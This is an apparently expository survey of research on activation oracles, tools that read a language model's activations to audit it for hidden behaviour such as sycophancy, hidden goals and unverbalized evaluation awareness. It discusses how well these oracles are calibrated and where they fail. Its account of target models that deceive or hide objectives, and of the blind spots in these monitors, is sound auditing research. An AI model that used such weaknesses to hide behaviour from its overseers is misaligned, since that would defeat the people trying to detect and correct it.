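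The increase in AUROC may also be partly due to how Cacioli grouped the data. At a temperature of 1, Mistral's AUROC is 0.713 in the original paper and 0.855 in the later one, for the same trials and the same uncorrected labels. The original analysis sorted probabilities into bins of equal width, while the later one used bins with equal numbers of answers. At low temperatures, most of Mistral's answers fall into a few of the equal-width bins, and the analysis can't rank answers within a bin. That would lower the measured AUROC until a higher temperature spread the answers out. The base model's slope also changed, from 0.78 in the original analysis to 1.18 in the later one, with or without the label correction. This undermines the finding that slopes were below 1 in every condition, at least for this model.

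A weaker version of the result still holds. In the later paper, Cacioli measured how much information a model's probabilities carry about whether its answers are correct. Between temperatures of 0.3 and 1.0, that amount hardly changed for three of the four models and rose clearly only for Llama-3-8B-Base. Accuracy fell with temperature for all four. Even without a large gain in sensitivity, there is a case against treating temperature as a pure threshold, because it changes which answers the model gives.

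Average log-probability is also an uncertain guide to truth. Cacioli found that, in most conditions, models assigned lower probabilities to correct answers from the answer key than to their own wrong answers. The same correct answers were well separated from randomly chosen wrong answers, with d_a between 1.7 and 3.4. The probabilities therefore tracked truth to some extent, but they were also higher for phrasing the models would naturally produce. A confabulated finding is in the auditor's own phrasing, so an operator who ranks findings by log-probability may put it near the top.

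These results come from compressed models with seven to nine billion parameters, and larger models may behave differently. The task also differs from auditing, because Cacioli's models judged their own answers, whereas an auditor examines another model. Every question had an answer, so no trial was equivalent to a clean control, where the right response is to report nothing. The experiment therefore doesn't show how temperature affects an auditor's false positive rate.

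## Yes-or-no questions put to activation oracles

Experiments with activation oracles come closer to real auditing than trivia questions do. The simplest thing to ask an oracle is a yes-or-no question, such as whether an answer flatters the user. In 2026 one group of researchers found that oracles did little better than chance on such tasks. Another group replied that the oracles could often tell the cases apart but answered "No" regardless. The difference matters because an operator can correct a badly placed threshold but can't do much with an oracle that has no evidence.

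### From activations to an answer

To question an oracle, the researcher first copies activations from one layer of the target, taking one vector (a list of numbers) for each token of interest. Karvonen and colleagues trained their oracles on vectors from a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through the target, and mostly tested them on vectors from the middle layer. The oracle's prompt gives the layer number, one question mark as a placeholder for each copied vector, and the question. A prompt with three vectors might read "Layer 18: ? ? ? Is this a positive sentiment?"

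The oracle starts to process this prompt like any other. After its second layer, the researcher's code changes the oracle's vector at each placeholder:

h′ = h + ‖h‖ × v / ‖v‖

Here h is the oracle's own vector, v is the one copied from the target, and the double bars mean length. The injection keeps only the direction of v. If h has a length of 10 and v a length of 300, the code shrinks v to a length of 10 before adding it to h. An earlier method replaced h with v, but when Karvonen and colleagues tried this at the second layer, the vectors at the placeholders grew 100,000-fold during training. After the injection, the oracle runs as an ordinary language model, and the researcher can read its answer or its logits for "Yes" and "No".

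The open-weight oracles are copies of the target's base model with a small set of extra weights. Karvonen and colleagues trained them only on activations from the original model and then applied them to fine-tuned versions. An auditor who does the same needs a version of the model from before the hidden behavior appeared, which may not exist.

The training set had about a million examples. In 600,000 of them, the oracle had to predict the words just before or after the copied activations. Another 336,000 were yes-or-no questions about ordinary texts, such as whether a review was negative or a statement was true. The remaining 64,000 were questions about the target's instructions, such as what tone they specified. "Yes" and "No" were about equally common in each yes-or-no task, so if an oracle later prefers one of them, an imbalance in those training answers can't explain it.

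### Sycophancy and the default "No"

Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026), in *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, tried the published oracles for Qwen3, a family of open-weight models, on tasks closer to what an auditor needs. For sycophancy, they collected about 200 prompts on which Qwen3-32B reliably switched its answer when a hint revealed the user's preference. They tested the oracle on ten responses with the hint and ten without. In the sycophantic responses, the model's written reasoning defended the user's choice but never mentioned the user. The researchers asked the oracle questions such as "Is this answer influenced by the user?"

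Given the activations from a whole response, the oracle separated the two groups with an AUC of 0.60. A *probe*, a simple classifier trained directly on the activations, reached 0.77, but the researchers tested it on its own training data, so that figure is probably too high. With ten responses of each kind, the oracle's AUC has a standard error of about 0.13, so it is compatible with no signal or with quite a strong one.

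Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, attribute the weak result largely to the threshold. They noticed that oracles built on Qwen often answer "No" whatever the question. In their own sycophancy test, the original oracle's accuracy was 0.50, which is chance, but its AUROC was 0.83 when they used the margin between the "Yes" and "No" logits as a score.

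Ten invented cases show how both figures can be true of the same oracle:

| | Five sycophantic responses | Five honest responses |
|---|---|---|
| Margin ("Yes" logit minus "No" logit) | −1.0, −1.5, −2.5, −3.5, −5.0 | −3.0, −4.0, −4.5, −5.5, −6.0 |
| Written answer | "No" every time | "No" every time |
| Flagged with the threshold at 0 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Flagged with the threshold at −3.75 | 4 of 5 | 1 of 5 |

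Every margin is below zero, so the oracle writes "No" ten times. Its written answers miss all the sycophancy and are right half of the time. But the sycophantic response has the higher margin in 21 of the 25 possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.84. Moving the threshold to −3.75 raises the accuracy to 80%.

Whether this explains the result that Jakkli and colleagues got is less clear, because they reported an AUC, and an AUC isn't supposed to depend on the threshold. It does if someone computes it from the written answers. A written "Yes" or "No" gives only one operating point, and the area under the curve through that point is

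AUC = ½ × (1 + hit rate − false-alarm rate)

In the invented example this is 0.5, no better than the accuracy. Two "Yes" answers among ten sycophantic responses and none among ten honest ones would give exactly 0.60. If the published 0.60 came from written answers, the default "No" may well explain it. If it came from logits, the threshold is irrelevant, and the small sample better explains the gap between 0.60 and 0.83.

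An AUROC of 0.83 is also only a moderate success. If the margins follow bell curves of equal width, it corresponds to a d′ of about 1.35, and even the best threshold would be right only 75% of the time. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, the oracle would catch 38% of the sycophantic responses.

The operator would also have to find the right threshold for each question. *Building better activation oracles*, a blog post by the same team, reports that asking whether a response is "somewhat sycophantic" instead of "sycophantic" can easily swing accuracy by 20 percentage points. The AUC stays relatively stable, so the rewording mostly shifts the margins up or down together. AUC is therefore a good metric to report when comparing oracles, but an auditor still has to give a verdict at some threshold.

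### Missing information, where the oracle accused too often

In another of Jakkli and colleagues' tests, the oracle made the opposite error. They wrote 25 pairs of problems, with one version complete and the other missing a fact needed for the answer. For example, the complete version gave the length and width of a swimming pool, and the incomplete one gave only its floor area. They picked 54 segments of the target's responses that don't reveal whether anything is missing, such as "That means we only need to", and asked the oracle about the activations at those words.

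| What the target was working on | Oracle reports missing information |
|---|---|
| Complete problem | 59% |
| Incomplete problem, in the target's own words | 78% |
| Incomplete problem, with the segment's words copied from the complete one | 57% |

The 59% is a false-alarm rate, because nothing was missing in those cases. Together with the 78% hit rate, it gives a d′ of 0.54 and a criterion of −0.50, which indicate weak evidence and a bias toward reporting that something is missing. Even this sensitivity may come from differences in wording. When the researchers kept the wording identical and varied only the underlying problem, the oracle gave the same verdict in 53 of 54 cases. It never correctly named the missing fact.

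The default "No" can't explain this result, although Bauer's team lists missing information among the tasks where it was part of the problem. A misplaced threshold hides a signal when nearly all cases fall on one side of it. Here the threshold split the clean cases 59% to 41%, so even a moderate difference in evidence would have changed many verdicts. With a d′ of 1, the oracle would have reported missing information in about 89% of the copied-word cases instead of 57%. The oracle seems to lack sensitivity, although the percentages are rough because the 54 segments come from only 25 pairs of problems.

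The reply doesn't cover the arithmetic test either, since that wasn't a yes-or-no question. The target was about to write the answer to a calculation, and the oracle had to predict it. It kept offering "10" and "12", whether the true answer was 138 or −8369. Jakkli and colleagues point out that the right number might have ranked high among the oracle's less likely answers, but they did not rigorously check this. One way to find out would be to score a list of candidate answers directly, as Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026) did for secret words in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*.

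A later experiment, reported in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026), scored the oracle by its logits from the start. The researchers trained Qwen3.5-27B to put a section sign (§) in its reply whenever it recognized a prompt as an evaluation, and not to mention evaluation in its written reasoning. They labeled each prompt by whether the sign appeared. They then asked an oracle whether the model believed it was in evaluation or in deployment, and used the difference between the logits for the two answers as the score.

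The best readout had a median AUC of 0.632 across four sets of prompts, with a range from 0.517 to 0.716. This median is somewhat inflated because the researchers picked the readout from 18 using the same data. When they switched off the oracle's extra weights and chose again from the 18, the untrained model reached 0.580. No threshold would make the oracle a usable detector for this task. The best probe did only slightly better, with a median of 0.661, so the activations may not contain much of this information in a form that current methods can read. The label is also imperfect, since the sign appeared mostly on exam-style questions and seldom on the safety tests.

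### Text inversion

A high AUROC shows that an oracle's answers carry information about the target, but that information may already be in the target's text. More than half of the training examples taught the oracles to reconstruct nearby words, so an oracle may reconstruct the text around an activation and answer from that, which researchers call *text inversion*. For example, if a target hesitates after writing about modular arithmetic, an oracle may correctly report that the target is uncertain about modular arithmetic, but anyone could have inferred this from the transcript.

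*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, 2025) called for benchmarks and controls that would separate the two. One such benchmark, PersonaQA, uses a target fine-tuned on the biographies of fictional people. The prompt contains only a person's name, so reconstructing it doesn't help an oracle answer a question about, for example, that person's favorite food. In Karvonen and colleagues' version, open-weight oracles answered about 14% of such questions correctly, versus about 5% for the same models without oracle training. An oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 reached 35%. Oracles can therefore extract some information that is not in the text, though they answered most questions incorrectly.

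Jakkli and colleagues tested for text inversion using backtracking, where a reasoning model stops and reconsiders. They collected 2,300 cases in which the preceding text did not make the reason for backtracking obvious, and asked the oracle what the model was uncertain about. About 10% of the answers were both specific and correct, and about 5% remained after they removed cases that a language model could solve from the preceding text alone.

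They then took cases the oracle had got right and planted a different mistake earlier in the reasoning, leaving the words at the probed position unchanged. The oracle switched to the new reason in eight of the 15 edited cases, and all eight answers repeated a keyword from just before the probed words. It kept its old answer in five cases and gave a wrong new one in two.

Bauer and colleagues partly attribute the backtracking result to the oracle's limited input, since Jakkli and colleagues had given it activations from only a handful of tokens. On a backtracking task with Qwen3-8B, the original oracle's answers scored 1.26 out of 5 with only the last token's activations and 2.10 with those of the last 50. The second score was higher than Qwen3-8B's own score when it read the full text, which is some evidence against pure text inversion. But the score is still low, and a wider window also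 gives the oracle more text to reconstruct. In a footnote, Bauer and colleagues mention an early run in which a model trained on the text instead of the activations performed about as well as the oracle, although they don't consider it strong evidence.

A stricter control keeps the text the same and changes what is true of the model. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) tested two models that both denied having a certain hidden goal, one truthfully and one falsely. Their probe distinguished the two with an AUC of 99.5%. That result is for a probe trained on a large set of falsehoods, but it shows that activations can reveal a lie that can't be detected from the text.

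An oracle can also answer from its own general knowledge, without using the activations. Jakkli and colleagues asked oracles whether Qwen3 was hiding information about three topics censored in China. The oracles detected censorship in five of nine attempts with activations and in seven of nine without them. An oracle that reports censorship when it has nothing to examine would presumably report it for a model that hides nothing, so these detections are very weak evidence. The workshop version of the study, *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* (2026), recommends also running every test without activations as a standard check.

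In a subtler form of this problem, an oracle might combine clues from the target's activations and report a conclusion that the activations don't contain. Anthropic gives the example of a target that represents several clues that a user is Irish, but not the conclusion itself. Running the oracle without activations would not expose this error, because the clues do come from the target.

### Vagueness as a way to avoid being wrong

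Many of the oracles' free-text answers were too general to check. Jakkli and colleagues asked an oracle 77 questions about 33 responses in mathematics, physics and logic, and a Claude Opus model judged 49.4% of the answers vague or generic. A typical vague answer was "The model is uncertain about its calculations", which fits almost any difficult calculation.

A statement like this is about equally true of guilty and innocent targets, so it doesn't help tell them apart. A lenient grader counts it as a hit and a strict one as a miss, but neither is likely to count it as a false accusation. An oracle that answers in generalities can therefore have a low false-alarm rate without being good at detection, much like an auditor with a very strict threshold. When these oracles gave details, they often invented them. An answer about a puzzle on arranging plates mentioned the letters of "BANANA", and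 one about melting ice cubes mentioned eggs laid by hens.

Bauer and colleagues suspect that the training data encouraged the oracle to be vague. Many of the questions about the target's instructions had answers that the activations probably didn't contain, so the oracle could only hedge or guess. The researchers replaced these with questions written by Claude Sonnet 4.6, which split the target's written reasoning in two and asked about the second part. The text of the first part wasn't supposed to reveal the answer, but its activations plausibly could.

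The new oracle gave more specific answers and at first produced more hallucinations. Bauer and colleagues attribute the rise to the change in style, since more of the answers were now definite enough to check. Suppose an oracle gives 100 answers, of which 50 are specific and 20 of those are false. After retraining, 90 are specific and 27 of those are false. Someone who compared only the number of hallucinations would prefer the old oracle, even though the share of specific claims that are false has fallen from 40% to 30% and the number of true specific claims has risen from 30 to 63.

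To measure these changes, Bauer and colleagues built AObench, a set of 11 tests. They cover sycophancy, missing information, hidden numbers and backtracking, and one checks whether the oracle's answers differ when the same words appear in different contexts. On a scale adjusted for chance, the original training recipe scored 0.244. The new questions alone raised the score to 0.310, and adding three further changes (activations from several layers, training on the target's own writing and a stronger injection) raised it to 0.435.

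The specificity score, also adjusted for chance, rose from 0.076 to 0.205. However, in their blog post, the team expresses doubts about the language model that judged vagueness and says this measure may not be very useful. The hallucination score (higher is better) rose from 68.8% to 84.6% once they allowed for the initial setback. This score averages four tests of whether the oracle gives obviously wrong answers, recognizes the subject area, detects missing information and predicts hidden numbers. An oracle could raise this average by getting better at arithmetic while inventing just as many details elsewhere.

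The average therefore cannot replace a false-alarm rate. An auditor would need to know how many answers are specific enough to check, what share of those are false, and how often the oracle makes such claims about clean controls. Bauer and colleagues acknowledge their improved oracles still hallucinate frequently, and suggest sampling several answers and keeping only those that recur.

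## Recovering a secret word: five ways to attach a confidence to an answer

For a yes-or-no question, the margin between two logits can serve as a confidence score. Free-form answers have no such margin, so an auditor needs another way to tell a well-founded answer from a guess. Torrielli and colleagues compared five methods on a task in which the oracle must name a secret word.

Each target plays Taboo with one of 20 secret words, such as "moon", "ship" or "blue". The researchers send the target one of 100 short messages, such as "Hint me", and copy its activations at the last ten tokens. They then ask the oracle one of three questions, such as "What is the secret word in this text?" Each combination of word, message and question is one sample, giving 6,000 samples per method and oracle.

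The researchers know the secret word, so a program can check the oracle's answer by comparing strings, and no language model has to judge whether a vague description is close enough. The word doesn't appear in the target's text, so reconstructing that text doesn't help the oracle. Without activations, the oracle's input would be the same for all 20 words, and it could be right at most one time in twenty. All four oracles beat that rate with every method.

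Testing a confidence measure also requires many right answers and many wrong ones. Torrielli and colleagues therefore decided against using a task about the user's gender, which oracles almost always get right, or PersonaQA, which they seldom get right. On the secret-word task, accuracy ranged from 17% to 65%, depending on the oracle and the method.

Karvonen and colleagues released two of the oracles, for Qwen3-8B and Gemma-2-9B. The third, for Gemma-3-27B, came from the research community, and Torrielli and colleagues trained the fourth themselves, for Qwen3.6-27B. The choice of layer greatly affects accuracy, which was only 6% with activations from halfway through Qwen3.6-27B. For three of the four oracles, Torrielli and colleagues used the layer that gave the highest accuracy on known secret words, which an auditor with no known answers couldn't do.

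### The five methods

The simplest confidence is the probability that the oracle assigned to its own answer. The oracle answers once with greedy decoding, and the researchers multiply the probabilities of the tokens that make up the answer word:

c = Π_t p(x_t | x_1, …, x_{t−1})

Torrielli and colleagues call this the log probability method. They expected its confidence values to be too low, because it counts only one way of writing the answer.

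The second method, agreement, asks the same question 20 times at a temperature above zero and reduces each reply to one word. The most common word becomes the answer, and its share of the samples becomes the confidence:

c = (samples that give the most common word) / 20

In the third method, the researchers wait until the oracle has answered, then ask it "On a scale of 0 to 100, how confident are you?" and divide the number it writes by 100.

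The fourth puts the same question but offers five labels, from "very low" to "very high". The oracle doesn't write a label. Instead, the researchers compute the probability of each one and take the share that goes to the top label:

c = P("very high") / Σ_labels P(label)

The last method, forced choice, requires a list of possible answers. The researchers compute the probability that the oracle would write each of the 20 words and divide it by the total for all 20:

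c(w) = P(w) / Σ_candidates P(v)

The word with the highest share is the answer, and its share is the confidence.

The methods can disagree, as in an invented case where the secret word is "leaf". The oracle would write "secret" with a probability of 40%, "password" with 15%, "leaf" with 12% and "moon" with 2%. The other 18 candidates have 1% between them, and the remaining 30% goes to other words outside the list. Greedy decoding gives "secret" with a confidence of 40%. About eight of 20 samples also give "secret", so agreement produces the same wrong answer at the same confidence. Forced choice counts only the 20 candidates, which total 15%. "Leaf" has 12 of those 15 points, so it wins with a confidence of 80%.

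### Results on four oracles

Each cell gives accuracy, ECE and AUROC, in that order. AUROC here measures how well the confidence separates right answers from wrong ones.

| Method | Qwen3-8B | Gemma-2-9B | Gemma-3-27B | Qwen3.6-27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log probability | 41%, 0.26, 0.84 | 22%, 0.04, 0.67 | 43%, 0.15, 0.91 | 23%, 0.13, 0.84 |
| Agreement of 20 samples (T = 1) | 40%, 0.06, 0.83 | 22%, 0.18, 0.72 | 43%, 0.13, 0.89 | 23%, 0.15, 0.85 |
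| Written number | 41%, 0.58, 0.52 | 22%, 0.78, 0.50 | 43%, 0.56, 0.53 | 23%, 0.75, 0.40 |
| Probability of "very high" | 41%, 0.43, 0.81 | 22%, 0.18, 0.64 | 43%, 0.09, 0.81 | 23%, 0.07, 0.78 |
| Forced choice | 65%, 0.08, 0.94 | 59%, 0.09, 0.92 | 55%, 0.13, 0.96 | 53%, 0.08, 0.94 |

On all four oracles, forced choice has the highest accuracy and AUROC, and the written number has the worst ECE and AUROC. The order of the other methods varies by oracle. Forced choice never has the lowest ECE, although its ECE is always reasonably low.

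A low ECE can be nearly useless on its own. On Gemma-2-9B, log probability has the lowest ECE in the table but separates right answers from wrong ones poorly.

The 6,000 samples come from only 20 words, some much easier than others, so these figures are less certain than the sample size suggests. With agreement at a temperature of 1, the Qwen3-8B oracle found "moon" in 83% of samples and "rock" in 12%. The Gemma-2-9B oracle never found "song" or "wave". Torrielli and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison on random resamples of whole words. Forced choice had the highest AUROC, and the written number the lowest, in at least 99.8% of resamples. The ranking of the best and worst methods is reliable, but the ECE on a new set of words could be quite different.

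### Why a list of candidates helps so much

Most of the gain in accuracy comes from samples where the oracle didn't name any candidate. Of the wrong answers in free text, 98% on Qwen3-8B and nearly 100% on the others contained none of the 20 words. The oracle wrote either nothing or "secret", "password" or "yes", often repeating a word from its question. Forced choice recovered the right word in 32% to 48% of these samples, compared with the 5% expected from guessing.

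For Qwen3-8B, this accounts for nearly all of the improvement. The oracle was wrong in 58.6% of samples, and forced choice corrected about 40% of those. That adds 23 percentage points, raising accuracy from 41% to about 64%. For Gemma-3-27B, the same calculation gives 61%, but the measured accuracy was 55%, so forced choice must have missed about one in seven of the words that free text had found.

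The activations can contain useful evidence that sampling never brings out. In 44% of cases on Qwen3-8B, none of the 20 sampled answers named the secret word, and forced choice found it in 23% of those cases. *Current activation oracles are hard to use* had already found tentative evidence of this in a multiple-choice test on backtracking with only 15 questions, where the oracle picked the right option 66% of the time.

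Torrielli and colleagues explain the gain by *surface form competition*, a term from the 2021 paper *Surface Form Competition* by Holtzman, West and colleagues. Holtzman's team asked language models multiple-choice questions, such as what a person should use to submerge himself in water. The correct option was "whirlpool bath", but a model also gives probability to "bathtub", which is just as correct and much more common. Because the probabilities of all strings add up to 100%, "whirlpool bath" can get less than a wrong option such as "puddle". Generic replies such as "I don't know" also take some of the probability.

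*Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) defines the effect more narrowly, as the probability that synonyms take from the listed options. By that definition, "secret" is a wrong answer that the oracle scores higher than "leaf", not a competitor to it. Forced choice removes wrong answers that are off the list, but it can still undercount a word with many synonyms. If an oracle splits its evidence for "ship" among "ship", "boat" and "vessel", only the evidence for "ship" counts, which gives words with fewer synonyms an advantage.

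Holtzman and colleagues' remedy is to divide each option's probability by the probability it would have without the question:

score(y) = P(y | question) / P(y | a neutral prompt)

This gives higher scores to options that are rare in general but fit the question well. With the largest GPT-3 model, accuracy rose from 33.2% to 58.0% on one science test but fell from 73.5% to 63.3% on another. An auditor could try the equivalent by running the oracle without activations and dividing each candidate's original probability by its probability in that run. That would correct for an oracle that favors "moon" regardless of the target's secret word. Torrielli and colleagues' forced-choice method doesn't include this correction.

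The list of candidates can also be used to filter answers without computing a confidence. On Qwen3-8B, 41.4% of free-text answers were right, and only about 1.2% were wrong but named a candidate. If an auditor accepted only answers on the list, about 97% of the accepted answers would be right. This makes the free-text AUROCs less impressive than they look. They mostly measure whether a word like "leaf" gets a higher confidence than "secret", "password" or an empty reply, which a human reader could easily reject. They are a much weaker measure of whether confidence can expose a plausible wrong answer.

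Real audits are unlikely to be so easy. A list of suspected behaviors would probably include those that auditors often suspect, such as sycophancy, so false accusations would be on the list too.

Every target in the experiment also had a secret, so there were no clean controls. This is a particular problem for forced choice, which always names a candidate and gives a confidence relative only to the other candidates. If the oracle gave "leaf" a probability of 0.08% on a clean target and the other 19 candidates 0.02% together, forced choice would report "leaf" with 80% confidence, as in the earlier example, where "leaf" had 12%. An operator would also need to check the list's total probability, or run the same procedure on clean controls to measure how often it reports high confidence when there is no secret.

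### Keeping only the most confident answers

An auditor with limited time can sort the answers by confidence and act only on the most confident ones. Torrielli and colleagues plotted accuracy against the share of answers kept. With forced choice, the most confident half of the answers was at least 90% correct on every oracle.

On Qwen3.6-27B, where forced choice was right in 53% of all samples, this means the more confident half held at least 45 of every 53 right answers. The less confident half was right at most 17% of the time. An auditor who set the threshold at the median confidence would discard few correct answers and avoid most of the wrong ones. For the written number the curve is flat, so keeping only the most confident answers does not help.

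Unlike AUROC, the curve shows how many answers an auditor can keep at a given precision, which is useful in practice. But it also depends on how many answers were right in the first place. In free text, the Qwen3.6-27B oracle was right in 23% of samples, so even with a perfect ranking, the top half of its answers would be only 47% accurate. Forced choice therefore leads in this comparison partly because its answers are better and only partly because its ranking is better.

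### Why the written number fails

On Gemma-2-9B, the oracle wrote "100" on essentially every sample. A constant confidence can't rank right answers above wrong ones, so the AUROC is 0.50, and the ECE of 0.78 is the gap between 100% and an accuracy of 22%. On Qwen3.6-27B, the AUROC was below 0.5 because the stated confidence was on average higher for wrong answers. In one pair of samples from a target hiding the word "blue", the oracle gave 100% confidence for both a right answer and a wrong one, while agreement was 75% for the right answer and 10% for the wrong one.

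The likely cause is a tendency inherited from the chat model the oracle was built on. Chat models usually state high confidence whether or not they are right, and Torrielli and colleagues think the oracle does the same regardless of the activations it receives. Karvonen and colleagues did not train their oracles to express uncertainty, so training did not correct this tendency.

The logits still contain some of the missing information. When the researchers scored the five labels, "very high" was the most probable on nearly every sample, so making the oracle pick one would have been as uninformative as before. But the probability of "very high" tended to be larger when the answer was right. The logits were also informative when oracles wrote "No" to every question about sycophancy.

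The label probabilities rank answers well, but they aren't reliable as literal probabilities of being right. On Qwen3.6-27B, the researchers tried two other ways to turn the labels into a number. One counted "high" as well as "very high", and the other averaged all five labels on a scale from 0.1 to 0.9. AUROC was between 0.78 and 0.82 for all three versions, but ECE ranged from 0.07 to 0.33. The words "very high" don't specify how often an answer should be right, so a low ECE here is largely luck. An operator without access to logits can't use this method and has to fall back on repeated sampling.

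### When agreement can be read as a probability

If an oracle gives the same answer in 15 of 20 samples, it isn't obvious why that answer should be right 75% of the time. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) offers an explanation for base models, which have only learned to predict text. Suppose such a model gives one answer 70% of the time on some kind of question, but is right only 60% of the time. It could then predict its training text better by lowering the probability of that answer. Training tends to find improvements this simple, so the gap should disappear. The argument requires that the model can tell, before it starts writing, how likely it is to give each answer, because it has to adjust its first words accordingly.

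They tested this in over 650 experiments on models with 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. For each question, they drew 50 answers at a temperature of 1 and grouped them by meaning. Base models that answered directly were nearly always well calibrated, even the small ones. Many chat models were not well calibrated, and most of those were overconfident. For one Mistral model, the base version and a version fine-tuned on example answers were better calibrated than a version also trained on people's preferences between answers.

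Reasoning before answering also made base models poorly calibrated on mathematics. They became underconfident, because the most common answer was almost always right but came up in only a modest share of the samples. An auditor that reasons at length before it reports may have the same problem.

An activation oracle doesn't meet the conditions for good calibration. It starts from a chat model, and its training included no targets with secret words, so there is no reason to expect agreement at a temperature of 1 to equal the probability of being right. Agreement came close to that probability on Qwen3-8B, with an ECE of 0.06, but was too high on Gemma-2-9B.

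Temperature offers a way to adjust it. A higher temperature spreads the samples over more words, so agreement falls, while accuracy falls more slowly. Torrielli and colleagues choose the temperature at which average agreement matches accuracy on a few words they already know:

average of c(T) ≈ accuracy(T)

For example, an oracle might be right about 21% of the time on the known words, with an average agreement of 40% at a temperature of 1, 27% at 1.5 and 21% at 1.75. The rule would select 1.75. The best temperature was different for each oracle, and nobody could have predicted it from the oracle's accuracy:

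| Oracle | ECE at T = 0.3 | ECE at T = 1 | Best T | ECE at best T | AUROC at T = 1 | AUROC at best T |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.33 | 0.06 | 1.0 | 0.06 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.45 | 0.13 | 1.3 | 0.12 | 0.89 | 0.88 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.61 | 0.18 | 1.75 | 0.04 | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 0.48 | 0.15 | 2.0 | 0.08 | 0.85 | 0.77 |

Five known words were enough to bring the ECE on the remaining words near the best value. The benefit depends on how bad the default was. On Gemma-3-27B, the rule lowered the ECE only from 0.135 to 0.124. Each known word requires a separately fine-tuned target with 300 samples, so an auditor who wants to tune an oracle this way has to build several models with known secrets first.

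Matching the averages doesn't guarantee calibration at every level of confidence, and tuning can even make the ranking worse. On Qwen3.6-27B, raising the temperature from 1 to 2 halved the ECE, but AUROC fell from 0.85 to 0.77 and accuracy from 22.5% to 17.2%. The auditor would gain more honest percentages and lose about a quarter of the right answers. With labeled examples in hand, it seems better to sample at the temperature that ranks best and then rescale the agreement rates, because rescaling leaves the ranking alone. On this oracle, that would be a temperature of 0.5 or 0.7, where AUROC was 0.86. Labeled examples also make the cheaper log probability method competitive. After rescaling, it was about as good as agreement and needed one generation instead of 20. (Whether a rescaling fitted on some words holds for others is a separate problem, which a later section takes up.)

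Calibration also depends on the number of samples. With three samples, the top answer has a share of 33% even when all three differ, so agreement overstates confidence. On Qwen3-8B, the ECE was 0.24 with three samples, 0.07 with ten and 0.06 with 20. AUROC hardly changed, from 0.81 to 0.83, so a few samples are enough to rank answers but not to give them accurate probabilities.

Torrielli and colleagues also tried to derive a confidence measure from the injection itself. They varied its strength from half to one and a half times the usual value and checked whether the answer stayed the same. This stability was somewhat informative on three oracles, with AUROCs of 0.68 to 0.76, but uninformative on Gemma-2-9B. Ordinary resampling worked better on all four.

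### The consensus filter

Bauer and colleagues use agreement among samples to decide whether to report an answer. They draw ten samples at a temperature of 1 and keep the answer only if at least eight agree. On the secret word task, the oracle was right 46.6% of the time without this filter. With the filter, 94.3% of the kept answers were right, but it kept answers for only 19.4% of the items.

It is worth working out what the filter throws away. Out of 1,000 items:

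| | Right answer | Wrong answer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kept | 183 | 11 | 194 |
| Discarded | 283 | 523 | 806 |
| Total | 466 | 534 | 1,000 |

The filter removes 98% of the wrong answers and 61% of the right ones. More than a third of what it discards is correct. In the terms of signal detection theory, its hit rate is 39% and its false-alarm rate 2%, which gives a d′ of about 1.8 and a strict criterion of about 1.2. (The totals treat the unfiltered accuracy as the accuracy of the most common answer. If a vote among ten samples is right more often than a single reply, the filter discards even more right answers.)

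Requiring a word to appear in at least eight of ten samples rejects many right answers. If the right word has a 70% chance of appearing in each sample, it will be the most common answer nearly every time, but it will reach eight mentions only 38% of the time. At 80% it passes 68% of the time, and at 90% it passes 93% of the time. A wrong answer with a 40% chance per sample passes about 1% of the time.

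An operator can trade precision against the number of right answers kept by changing the required share, and Bauer and colleagues report that this trade-off is smooth. The share has to be chosen for a specific temperature. At 0.3, Torrielli and colleagues' oracles repeated themselves so much that average agreement far exceeded accuracy, and an 80% rule would let through many more wrong answers.

Discarding 61% of right answers does less harm if the auditor can question the same target in several ways. If it made ten independent attempts, each with an 18.3% chance of producing a right answer that passes the filter, at least one would succeed 87% of the time. The chance that at least one wrong answer passes would also rise, from 1.1% to about 11%. The real gain would be smaller, because attempts on the same target are not independent.

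### No candidates and no known answers

An auditor looking for a hidden objective usually doesn't know what the objective might be, so there is no list of candidates to score. There may also be no similar targets with known answers on which to tune a temperature. Torrielli and colleagues consider this the hardest and most important case for auditing. They recommend agreement at a temperature of 1 because its worst ECE across the four oracles was 0.18, lower than that of any other free-text method.

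They also argue that ranking matters more here than calibrated probabilities. An auditor will investigate the most confident findings first and check each by hand, so the order determines what gets checked before time runs out. The top finding comes first whether its stated confidence is 90% or 60%. Log probability and agreement both gave a usable ranking without any labels, with an AUROC of at least 0.67 on every oracle.

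Ranking findings is a sensible way to organize an investigation, but it doesn't help the auditor decide when to stop or whether to accuse the target of anything. Auditing a clean model also produces a ranked list, with some confabulation at the top. If checking a finding is easy and conclusive, the auditor will soon discover the error. If the check is uncertain, as when a target denies the behavior or shows it only rarely, the auditor needs some idea of how often top-ranked findings are false.

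Exact matching probably makes the oracles look less useful for this kind of search than they are. If a target hides the word "leaf", an answer of "tree" counts as wrong, even though it would send a human investigator in the right direction. Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, scored near misses separately in their secret word experiments, with Claude Sonnet as the judge. In one condition, counting close associates of the word as correct raised an oracle's success rate from 35% to 51%.

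No confidence measure based on the oracle's own probabilities can be relied on to catch the failure behind that 35%. Bersia and Gaintseva trained some oracles on activations from the same target they were meant to read, expecting them to become specialists. An oracle trained on the ordinary base model recovered the secret word 94% of the time, and oracles trained on targets with other secrets did so 71% of the time, but oracles trained on targets hiding the same word did so only 35% of the time. A simple probe could still identify the word from the oracle's internal state, and switching off the oracle's extra weights in six of its middle layers raised the probability of the right word by a factor of 1.5 to 3.

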